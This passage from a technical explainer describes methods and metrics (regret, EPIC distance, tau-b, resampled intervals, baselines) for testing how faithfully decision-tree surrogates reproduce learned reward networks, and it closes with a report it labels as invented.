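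The experiment compared two rules for choosing splits. Bewley and Lecue originally chose the split that most reduced the variance of the shares within leaves, the squared-error rule that standard tree learners use. The newer rule tries each possible split, recalculates the trajectories' returns, and counts the comparisons the tree would get wrong, including ties. It keeps the split with the fewest errors, so it directly minimises the 0–1 loss. The researchers also tried splitting on the cross-entropy loss, but this took far more computation and overfitted more.

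Each resulting agent is scored by its regret ratio, which is the return lost by planning with the learned reward instead of the oracle, divided by the return lost by acting at random. If an agent earns −100 with the oracle, −148 with a tree and −500 at random, the tree's ratio is 48/400, or 0.12. The table gives the median ratio over 10 runs, with the best run in brackets.

| Task | Network | Preference-split tree | Variance-split tree |
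|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

Splitting on preferences cut the median ratio by 58% in Follow, 68% in Chase and 19% in Land. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) gives the same regret figures, so it is a second account of these experiments and not a replication. It adds that the networks' advantage in Chase and Land was small compared with the variation between runs.

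Some of the variance rule's disadvantage probably comes from fitting shares that are only a crude guess at each step's reward. A disastrous step gets the same share as the good flying before it. In distillation the rule would fit the network's actual values, so the gap might be smaller.

Shaping is a separate reason to split on preferences, and this one does apply to distillation. In the three-state example, a learner allowed one split and using squared error split on the current state, which gave the maximum regret. Suppose the learner instead compares the nine two-step trajectories from state 1 in pairs and counts how many pairs it orders the same way as the network N. N ranks one trajectory above the other in 31 pairs. Splitting on the current state gets 4 of these right. Splitting on whether the next state is 3 gets 24 right, more than any other single split, so the preference rule would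 choose it, and it gives no regret. This works only because all the trajectories start in the same state.

### Fewer preference errors, worse agents

In Follow and Land, the preference-split trees got fewer comparisons wrong than the networks, but agents trained on the networks' rewards performed better. In Follow, those agents matched the oracle's agents, while agents trained on the trees' rewards lost 12% of the possible return.

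The trees and networks had learned from these same comparisons, and only the trees had directly minimised the number of errors. On separate trajectories, the networks ranked flights at least as well as the trees in most cases. The result therefore shows only that a low error on the fitting data doesn't guarantee a good agent, which should also hold for distilled trees.

The trees' constant leaves may also have contributed. In Follow, the oracle's reward keeps rising as the agent gets closer, but a tree's reward stops rising once the agent reaches the tree's best leaf for distance. The tree often still orders two trajectories correctly because they differ enough in other ways.

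The gap between trees and networks was smaller on Land than on Follow. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees do relatively better when the true reward is complex and has sudden jumps, but they say this needs more experiments. A reward network's output usually varies smoothly with its inputs, even where the true reward jumps, so Follow may be the better guide to distillation.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al., 2023) describes another way that training can go wrong. When an agent optimises a reward that depends on the wrong features, it moves away from the training data into states where the learned reward is high but the true reward is low.

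### Correlations with the oracle

Bewley and colleagues also correlated each learned reward with the oracle's on single transitions, and used Kendall's tau to compare how the two ranked whole trajectories. They plotted both correlations over the course of learning. Preference-split trees generally did better than variance-split trees on both. The networks sometimes did slightly better than the preference-split trees, but not always.

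The two correlations did not always change together, since models could rank trajectories equally well but differ in how accurately they reproduced single rewards. This finding should apply almost unchanged to surrogates, because errors can cancel along a trajectory however the tree was produced.

The researchers call these comparisons policy-invariant, but they mean that every model was tested on the same data. Unlike EPIC, their method does not remove shaping from the rewards. A learned reward that included useful shaping would therefore have a lower correlation on single transitions, even if it trained a better agent.

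The negative regret ratios in the table mean that some agents did better with a learned reward than with the oracle. The researchers suggest improved shaping as a possible cause, which is plausible given how the agent planned. At each step, it searched for the sequence of ten actions with the highest total reward, took the first one and planned again. Over ten undiscounted steps, shaping adds Φ(s₁₀) − Φ(s₀) to the value of a plan, which favours plans that end in a state with a high potential. With a good potential, the value of a plan can therefore reflect the rest of the flight, beyond the ten-step horizon.

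The researchers generated the test data by having agents plan with the oracle, using a randomly chosen amount of planning effort for each flight. The 200 flights for each task ranged from nearly optimal to barely better than random. But none came from an agent trained on a learned reward, so the data may contain few of the transitions that a tree overvalues and that its own agent would seek out.

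In an appendix, the researchers mapped all 30 learned rewards for each task, along with the oracle, placing rewards with similar rankings close together. Agents trained on rewards further from the oracle tended to perform worse, with some exceptions. The maps also give the study's only direct comparison of trees with networks. Trees and networks produced broadly similar rankings for Land but more distinct ones for Chase, even though agents trained on either preference-split trees or networks performed well in Chase. An auditor therefore can't assume that a tree describes a network faithfully just because agents trained on each perform equally well.

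Performance did not drop much with a quarter of the comparisons or trajectories, and it improved little beyond 1,000 comparisons or 200 trajectories. Someone distilling a network can get far more labels than this, but the result suggests that more labels alone would not make a 20-leaf tree much more accurate. Better splits, better leaf values or a larger tree might improve accuracy more.

### A tree with 17 leaves

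Bewley and colleagues closely examined the best of the ten preference-split trees for Chase. Across all the steps in its 200 training trajectories, its rewards had a correlation of 0.903 with the oracle's, so even the best linear adjustment left 18% of the variance unexplained. Planning with the tree nonetheless did slightly better than planning with the oracle, with a regret ratio of −0.011.

The tree had learned the most important rule, a low reward below an altitude of 50, and its agents went below that altitude in only 8 of 500 flights. It had not learned that the ideal distance from the other jet is 20. Its lowest split on distance was at 43.3, so its distance splits could not separate 20 from 43, although the oracle's reward differs by 23 between them.

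The tree also used features that are not in the oracle's formula. One was closing speed, which is positive when the jets are moving apart, and the tree penalised positive values. The researchers see this as a sign of causal confusion, where the tree relies on features that only correlate with good flying, but they note that it may also be helpful shaping. Without discounting, a penalty proportional to the change in distance would be exact potential shaping, with minus the distance as the potential, but a split on closing speed only approximates such a penalty.

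Leaf 13 contained a single step, from the eighth-best trajectory in the data, so it got that trajectory's high average reward per step. But the leaf covers distances above 73, where the oracle's reward is always below −53. Since only one step out of 4,000 was affected, this error had almost no effect on the correlation. The agents still performed well, but another agent might have found the leaf and stayed there.

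The algorithm could create such a leaf because a split only needs to correct some of the predicted preferences, and the researchers list no minimum leaf size among their settings. A distilled tree can have the same fault, but it is easier to fix because one can sample more transitions within the leaf, as Bastani and colleagues do.

Rare leaves can also be correct and important. The leaf for flying too low contained only 30 steps, from four trajectories. The researchers traced its low reward to the comparisons behind it. In 49 of them, one trajectory entered this leaf and the other entered the neighbouring leaf for higher altitudes, and the oracle always preferred the trajectory that stayed higher. Deleting every rare leaf to avoid mistakes like the one in leaf 13 could therefore remove the main safety rule.

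### Soft and hard outputs from the same tree

Kalra and Brown used differentiable trees, in which each node sends an input left with some probability and right otherwise. The tree can produce a reward in two ways. The soft output is the average of the leaf values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. The hard output is the value of the most probable leaf.

A tree with one split might have a left leaf with a value of 0 and a right leaf with a value of 1. If an input goes left with probability 0.6, the soft output is 0.4 and the hard output is 0. If the probability falls to 0.49, the soft output rises only to 0.51, but the hard output jumps to 1. A reader can trace the hard output to a few decisions, whereas the soft output depends on every leaf.

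Kalra and Brown compared the two outputs in grids where each square shows a handwritten digit, and the reward for being on a square is the value of its digit. They used a tree with 4 leaves for the smaller grid, which had digits from 0 to 3, and a tree with 16 leaves for the larger one, which had all ten digits. For each model, they measured how many of 25,000 held-out preferences it predicted correctly, and the return of an agent trained on it as a share of the best possible return.

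| Grid and reward | Preferences predicted | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–3, soft tree | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| Digits 0–3, hard tree | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| Digits 0–3, network | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0–9, soft tree | 90.8% | 97.3% |
| Digits 0–9, hard tree | 81.8% | 92.9% |
| Digits 0–9, network | 92.4% | 97.7% |

Within each grid, higher prediction accuracy went with better agents, but this did not hold between grids. In another version of the trees, each leaf's reward had to come from a fixed list. With hard outputs, these trees predicted 77.1% of preferences in the smaller grid and 68.5% in the larger one, but the agents' returns were 71.7% in the smaller grid and 79.6% in the larger. An accuracy threshold for an acceptable surrogate in one task may therefore be wrong for another.

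The results were less clear in two Atari games, where the reward model had to work from raw video frames. Kalra and Brown trained trees with and without a penalty that encouraged each node to send inputs left and right equally often. They reported the interquartile mean score, the average of the middle half of the results. In Breakout, the best tree with soft outputs scored 29.3, the best with hard outputs scored 16.6, and the network scored 48.9. In Beam Rider, the corresponding scores were 94.9, 64.1 and 254.9. Hard outputs did better than soft outputs in one of the four direct comparisons, Breakout without the penalty. Scores varied widely between runs. The researchers suspect that hard outputs give the agent too sparse a signal.

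A surrogate tree's soft and hard outputs are effectively different reward functions, so they need separate fidelity scores. In the larger grid, their preference accuracy differed by nine percentage points. An auditor who reads the tree as a set of hard rules needs the hard output's score, because a high score for the soft output would mislead them. The soft output's score matters if an agent will train on the blended rewards.

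Reading one of the Beam Rider trees showed that it gave no reward for destroying an enemy ship. The game flashes yellow both when a ship is destroyed and when the player loses a life, and training had apparently linked the flash to losing in the tree. Agents trained on the trees learned to hide at the edge of the screen without firing, and so did agents trained on the network. The network may have the same flaw, but similar behaviour doesn't prove that it does. Kalra and Brown suggest distilling existing reward networks into differentiable trees as future work, which would allow a direct check.

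### Recent trees, code and rules

Li (2025) came closer to distillation by asking 34 language models to choose between pairs of responses and fitting trees of depth 3 to their choices. The trees' inputs were human ratings of five qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity. The tree for GPT-4o split first on helpfulness, while the one for Llama-3.1-8B split first on verbosity. But Li does not report how often each tree reproduced its model's choices, so it is unclear how much of Llama's behaviour the verbosity rule explains.

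Li also built a reward model by adding a depth-3 tree to an existing reward network. Li retrained the network's last layer to predict the five ratings, then fitted the tree to human preferences. The resulting model scored 95.4 on RewardBench, a test of agreement with preferred responses, compared with 94.3 for the original network. The improvement is evidence against fidelity to the original, since an exact copy would also have scored 94.3. The tree takes the difference between two responses' ratings and returns the probability that one is better, so it doesn't give each response a separate reward. A tester could therefore measure its agreement with a network on pairs of responses, but not its EPIC distance from that network.

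In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write reward code and repeatedly improve it until it fitted expert demonstrations. They report highly accurate rewards and strong policies in simulated movement, grid-world and Android tasks. But their reference is the expert's behaviour, so these results do not measure fidelity to a reward network either.

*ORCAID* (2026) reports fidelity to a policy network rather than a reward network. It distils the policy into readable rules and reports the squared error of the rules' actions and the ratio of the rules' return to the original policy's. By both measures, the same competing rule learner generally came closest to ORCAID. In one balancing task, though, small errors in the actions had a large effect on stability, and that competitor's return ratio varied widely. For a reward surrogate, the equivalent measures would be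 its error against the reward network and the return, under that network's reward, of an agent trained on the surrogate.

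## Running and reporting a fidelity test

A tester should decide how the surrogate will be used before computing any score, because the use determines which differences from the network are harmless. The table shows the resulting choices for three common uses.

| Use | Harmless differences | What to distil | Primary score | Score that can contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the reward | Shaping, scale | Simplified reward | EPIC or STARC distance | Tau-b for trajectories with the same start |
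| Predicting choices between clips | Constant offset, if clips are equally long | Raw network | KL divergence | Agreement on close pairs |
| Training an agent | Shaping, scale | Either | Regret | Largest errors in each leaf |

If a task never ends, a constant offset is also harmless for reading and training.

The two scores should detect different failures. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a model that predicts a robot's movements and estimates its own errors. The estimates ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but a ranking score alone would have missed that their scale was wrong. In the released version, only 4.6% of errors at that horizon were within one estimated standard deviation, when about 68% should have been.

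### Simplifying the network's reward

A tree that imitates the raw network has to use some of its leaves to fit shaping. Jenner and Gleave's reward preprocessing method looks for an equivalent reward that is easier to read, and the tree can imitate that reward instead. The method needs a definition of which rewards are equivalent and a cost function that is low for readable rewards. Their experiments allow potential shaping but not rescaling, so the method only has to search for a potential Φ.

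In a small grid, Φ is a table with one value per state. In larger tasks it is usually a small neural network. Gradient descent adjusts Φ to minimise one of two costs, averaged over a chosen distribution of transitions:

sparse cost = average of f(r′ₜ)

smooth cost = average of f(r′ₜ − r′ₜ₊₁)

Here r′ₜ is the shaped reward at step t, and f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). The sparse cost is low when most transitions have rewards near zero, which lets a reader concentrate on the few that don't. The smooth cost is low when the reward changes little from one step to the next, which lets a reader follow its trend. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people the results of several costs, because no single formula captures readability. The method only needs to query the reward network, so it works with any architecture.

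Any potential Φ that is zero in final states gives a reward exactly equivalent to the network's. A poor search for Φ therefore leaves the reward harder to read but doesn't make it wrong. The tester introduces errors only when fitting the tree.

In the three-state example, the average absolute value of N's outputs is 1.78. The lowest average any potential can achieve is 0.33, and only F achieves it. A tree that splits on the current and next states needs nine leaves to copy N exactly but only two to copy F.

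Jenner and Gleave tested the method in a 10 × 10 grid, on the goal-square reward described earlier and on a reward for following a diagonal path to the goal. They disguised each reward with three kinds of shaping, based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random potentials. Minimizing either cost recovered something close to the original reward, even for the path reward, which isn't sparse.

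Rewards learned from synthetic preferences still looked noisy after preprocessing, though the goal square tended to stand out more. Rewards inferred from expert demonstrations were even further from the true reward, and shaping could not make them match it.

In mountain car, which has continuous states, the researchers plotted the reward along an expert's trajectories. They trained one network on preferences based on the true reward and another on preferences based on a shaped version, which imitated people who reward progress. Preprocessing made both rewards much simpler, especially the second, though some noise remained in both. The sparse cost worked better than the smooth one.

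To find out where the noise came from, they also preprocessed shaped versions of the true reward, with no learning involved. This gave simple curves without noise, so the noise in the learned rewards was probably error that the networks had learned. A small tree will average much of this error away, which makes the tree easier to read but less faithful to the network. An auditor looking for the network's faults may need to see that error. Preprocessing might remove more of the noise if it could change the reward in other ways in addition to shaping, but the new reward might then have different optimal policies in some environments.

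Jenner and Gleave warn that an agent may learn different behaviour from two equivalent rewards, because shaping affects how easily it learns. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains how this can happen with a standard learning algorithm, where adding shaping is the same as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. In a 25 × 25 grid with an ideal potential, an agent with initial estimates of 0 quickly learned to reach the goal, but agents with initial estimates of −1 or 1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

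If the surrogate must also predict the network's choices between clips, the tester has to subtract γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the surrogate's outputs. When Φ is a neural network, the surrogate combined with Φ is not fully readable, so distilling the raw network is usually simpler.

### Holding out whole trajectories

Neighbouring steps of a trajectory are often nearly identical. If the tester assigns transitions to the fitting and test sets at random, many test transitions will have a near-duplicate in the fitting set, and the score will overstate the surrogate's fidelity.

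The effect of overlap between training and test data on measured error varies. *Protocol before progress* (2026) reports that letting the same ships appear in both sets lowered the error of a model that predicts ship paths by 23%, relative to a constant-velocity forecast. In *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, Shulman (2026) replaced a quarter of a drone model's training data with data from the test flights. The error at one second fell by 12.1%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 0.0735 metres to a rise of 0.0011 metres.

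The effect is probably smaller for a 20-leaf tree, which can't memorise many trajectories, but it should grow with the tree's size. The tester can easily avoid it by dividing the trajectories into three groups: one for fitting the tree and the potential Φ, one for choosing the tree's size, and one for the final scores. Any trajectory used to find or repair a fault belongs in the fitting group.

Shulman had also decided in advance to count the result as positive only if the error fell by at least 10% and the whole interval lay below zero. The result met only the first condition, so Shulman reported it as negative, even though the intervals at half a second and two seconds lay wholly below zero. Testers should also set the criteria for a fidelity test in advance, because with several scores and distributions, they can nearly always find one combination that looks good.

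The plan should also specify the test distributions. If a simulator is available, a reasonable set is rollouts from a policy that switches between expert and random behaviour, policies trained on the network, and policies trained on the surrogate, each scored separately.

### Intervals

Steps from the same trajectory don't count as independent evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the two extremes for exam questions that come in groups. A group counts as one observation if its answers are always all right or all wrong, and each answer counts separately if they are unrelated. Suppose a test set has 200 trajectories of 50 steps, and the errors within a trajectory have a correlation of 0.2. The 10,000 transitions are then equivalent to 10,000/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 930, independent ones. A confidence interval for the average error that treated all 10,000 as independent would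 be 3.3 times too narrow.

The simplest remedy is to resample whole trajectories:

1. Draw 200 trajectories at random from the 200 in the test set, allowing repeats, and keep every step of each.
2. Compute the score on this new set.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) resampled groups because the usual formula for grouped data applies to averages, and some of its scores were correlations. Resampling groups therefore also suits R², tau-b and EPIC. For tau-b, the tester should draw the trajectories first and then form pairs, leaving out any pair made of two copies of the same trajectory. To compare two surrogates, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends scoring both on the same draws, which gives an interval for the difference between their scores.

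The method needs a reasonable number of trajectories. Singh had only four in one test, and there are just 256 ways to draw four from them with replacement, or 35 if the order doesn't matter. Resampling smaller units would have given narrower but incorrect intervals.

Policies also vary, so 200 rollouts from two trained policies show little about what a third would do. Shulman tested 20 training runs on 26 flights and did not treat the 520 results as independent, because results from the same run or the same flight tend to be similar. A tester who trains several policies should likewise resample the policies and their rollouts.

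An interval can't account for transitions that are missing from the test set. If the test set for tree P contains no 3→3 move, the tree's squared error is 0 in every resample, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.

### Baselines

A score is hard to interpret unless the tester knows what a trivial model would get. For R², the natural baseline is a model that always predicts the same value. In one of Singh's comparisons, six rival models predicted the robot's movements over 368 steps less accurately than a constant equal to the average of the training data. EPIC is undefined for a constant, so a tree with random leaf values can serve as the baseline instead.

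A linear model is a stronger baseline because it is often as easy to read as a tree. In Eshbaugh's insurance experiment, a linear surrogate explained 92% of the variance in a network's outputs, so a tree with the same R² would have been no improvement.

A second network trained on the same data with a different random seed is a useful baseline at the other end of the scale. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical settings and found that they gave the same response widely varying scores. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports a similar experiment with scores from 1 to 20. The median variance between models for the response that people preferred was between 3.81 and 5.14, depending on the type of prompt, which is a standard deviation of about 2.

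Some of this variation was a constant offset, which cancels when a model's score for the rejected response is subtracted from its score for the preferred one. The average variance of this difference was 2.37 for chat prompts and 0.09 for reasoning prompts. The tester should therefore compare the two networks using the same metric as for the surrogate, or harmless differences will make the baseline too easy to beat.

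If the tree is closer to the original network than the second network is, the tree's errors are smaller than the effect of changing the seed. The tree's distance from the second network is also worth measuring. If the tree matches both networks equally well, it has probably captured what both learned from the training data, and may have missed faults that only the original has.

Fitting also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that scores varied about twice as much between training runs of a language model as the usual error bars suggested. A tester can check for this variation in a surrogate by fitting it several times to different samples of trajectories.

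### Training new agents on the surrogate

If an agent will train on the surrogate, the test should include training new agents on it from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can fail to train a new policy, even when the policy that trained alongside it did well. The same could happen with a surrogate repeatedly refitted to one agent's rollouts.

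The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained agents on corrected rewards with new seeds, and they performed almost optimally in traffic, insulin-dosing and pandemic simulations. But in the insulin task, performance got worse when training ran for much longer than it had during reward correction. A tester should therefore train agents on the surrogate with several seeds, for at least as long as the real agent will train, and compare them with agents trained on the network for the same time.

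### Score and tree size

A score for one tree doesn't show whether a slightly larger tree would be much better. *ORCAID* enlarged each of its policy surrogates until the test error stopped improving, then plotted performance against size. This plot is easy to make for reward trees, because pruning merges leaves one pair at a time and gives a tree of every size down to a single leaf. Bewley and colleagues chose among these trees using a penalty of 0.005 per leaf for every task, but they suggest that tuning the penalty for each task might improve performance.

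The plot should show one curve for trees fitted to the raw network, another for trees fitted to the simplified reward, and the baselines as horizontal lines. All the trees should be scored with the same metric, such as EPIC distance from the network. If the simplified curve reaches a good score with far fewer leaves than the raw curve, much of the raw reward's complexity was shaping. If both curves are still improving at 100 leaves, the network's reward is probably too complicated for a readable tree, and a formula or different input features may work better.

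A reward tree's size can be measured by its depth as well as its number of leaves. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled policies into about 40,000 trees, linear models and small networks. They used file size to estimate how hard a whole policy is to read, and running time to estimate how hard a single decision is to follow. In a reward tree, the number of leaves corresponds to file size and depth to running time. A large tree can be slow to read but quick to follow, because each decision uses only one path. No type of model gave the best trade-off on every task, so it makes sense to try a formula as well as a tree.

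### Reading the scores together

The next table lists scores for the three surrogates in the three-state example and for the formula that copies N's shaping but gives −0.1 instead of 1 for entering state 3. Tau-b compares two-step trajectories from state 1 only when they end in the same state. The second R² column covers the transitions that N's optimal policy makes.

| Surrogate | R², all moves equal | R², N's optimal policy | Tau-b | EPIC distance | Regret |
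|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | −0.03 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0.63 | 0.31 | −0.82 | 0.97 | 2 |
| P | 0.76 | −0.13 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Shaping copied, goal −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

No single column explains what is wrong with a surrogate, but combinations of scores often do.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Low R², EPIC distance near 0 (F) | The network contains shaping that the surrogate leaves out | Keep the surrogate for reading. Add the shaping back to predict choices between clips |
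| High R², poor ranking of trajectories (T and the last formula) | The surrogate fitted the shaping and missed the goal | Simplify the network's reward, then refit |
| Good scores that collapse on another distribution (P) | A local error | Find the leaf responsible, sample more transitions there and refit |
| Large EPIC distance, small STARC distance | Disagreement on impossible moves, or about how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes | Ignore it if the environment won't change |
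| Good ranking of long trajectories, poor ranking of short segments | Errors that cancel along a trajectory, or shaping that matters only over short segments | Compare segments with the same start and end |

The patterns are clues and can have other causes. For instance, a difference in scale or offset also gives a low R² with an EPIC distance of 0, but the plain correlation is then 1, whereas F's is only 0.57. T's splits were adequate, so the tester can first try refitting its leaf values. The formula with the reversed goal needs a new term.

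P's collapse is easy to see because one bad move makes up half of the moves in N's optimal policy. In a larger task, the drop may be small, and the list of errors by leaf will often be more informative than the overall score.

### A model report

The following report is invented, including the robot, the network and every number. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
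| Use | Reading the reward before training a delivery robot |
| Network | Trained on 4,000 human comparisons of clips |
| Surrogate | Tree with 20 leaves and a depth of 6, fitted to the simplified reward (sparse cost) |
| Test data | 600 held-out trajectories, 200 from each of three sources |
| Rule set in advance | Whole interval for EPIC distance below 0.30 on every source |
| EPIC distance, mixed expert and random policy | 0.21 (0.18 to 0.25) |
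| EPIC distance, five policies trained on the network | 0.23 (0.19 to 0.28) |
| EPIC distance, five policies trained on the tree | 0.36 (0.27 to 0.44) |
| Tau-b, same start state, mixed policy | 0.80 (0.75 to 0.84) |
| R² against the raw network, mixed policy | 0.38 |
| Baselines, EPIC distance, mixed policy | Random leaves 0.70, linear model 0.39, second network 0.12 |
| Other sizes, EPIC distance, mixed policy | 10 leaves 0.30, 40 leaves 0.19 |
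| Worst leaf | Carrying a parcel with battery below 10%. 31 test transitions from 6 trajectories, with rewards up to 2.4 standard deviations too high |

In this invented conclusion, the tree fails the rule because its distance is too large on rollouts of policies trained on the tree. These policies often keep delivering parcels when the battery is nearly empty, which the tree rewards much more than the network does. On the other two sources, the tree approximates the network fairly well, and clearly better than a linear model does. The low R² is probably due to shaping. Doubling the number of leaves helps little, so the next step is to collect more transitions with a low battery, refit the tree and test it on new rollouts. Until then, readers should not rely on the tree when the battery is low.

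### Why there is no universal pass mark

The limit of 0.30 in the invented report would not work as a general standard, because the same EPIC distance can accompany very different regrets, depending on the environment and where the errors are. The distance also depends on the coverage distribution, so a tester could meet a fixed limit by choosing easy transitions. Kalra and Brown's results in two grids showed the same problem with preference accuracy.

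Someone who uses a tree to suggest questions about a network can also tolerate errors that would be unacceptable if the tree replaced the network.

A tester can still set a limit for a particular task and use. If γ is 0.9 and the largest acceptable loss of return is 4, the bound 2ε/(1 − γ) guarantees an acceptable result when no reachable transition has an error above 0.2. Few small trees will meet this limit. The tester can instead train agents on several surrogates of different quality, measure their regret, and see which scores went with acceptable losses. A limit found this way needs rechecking if the environment, the network or the training method changes.
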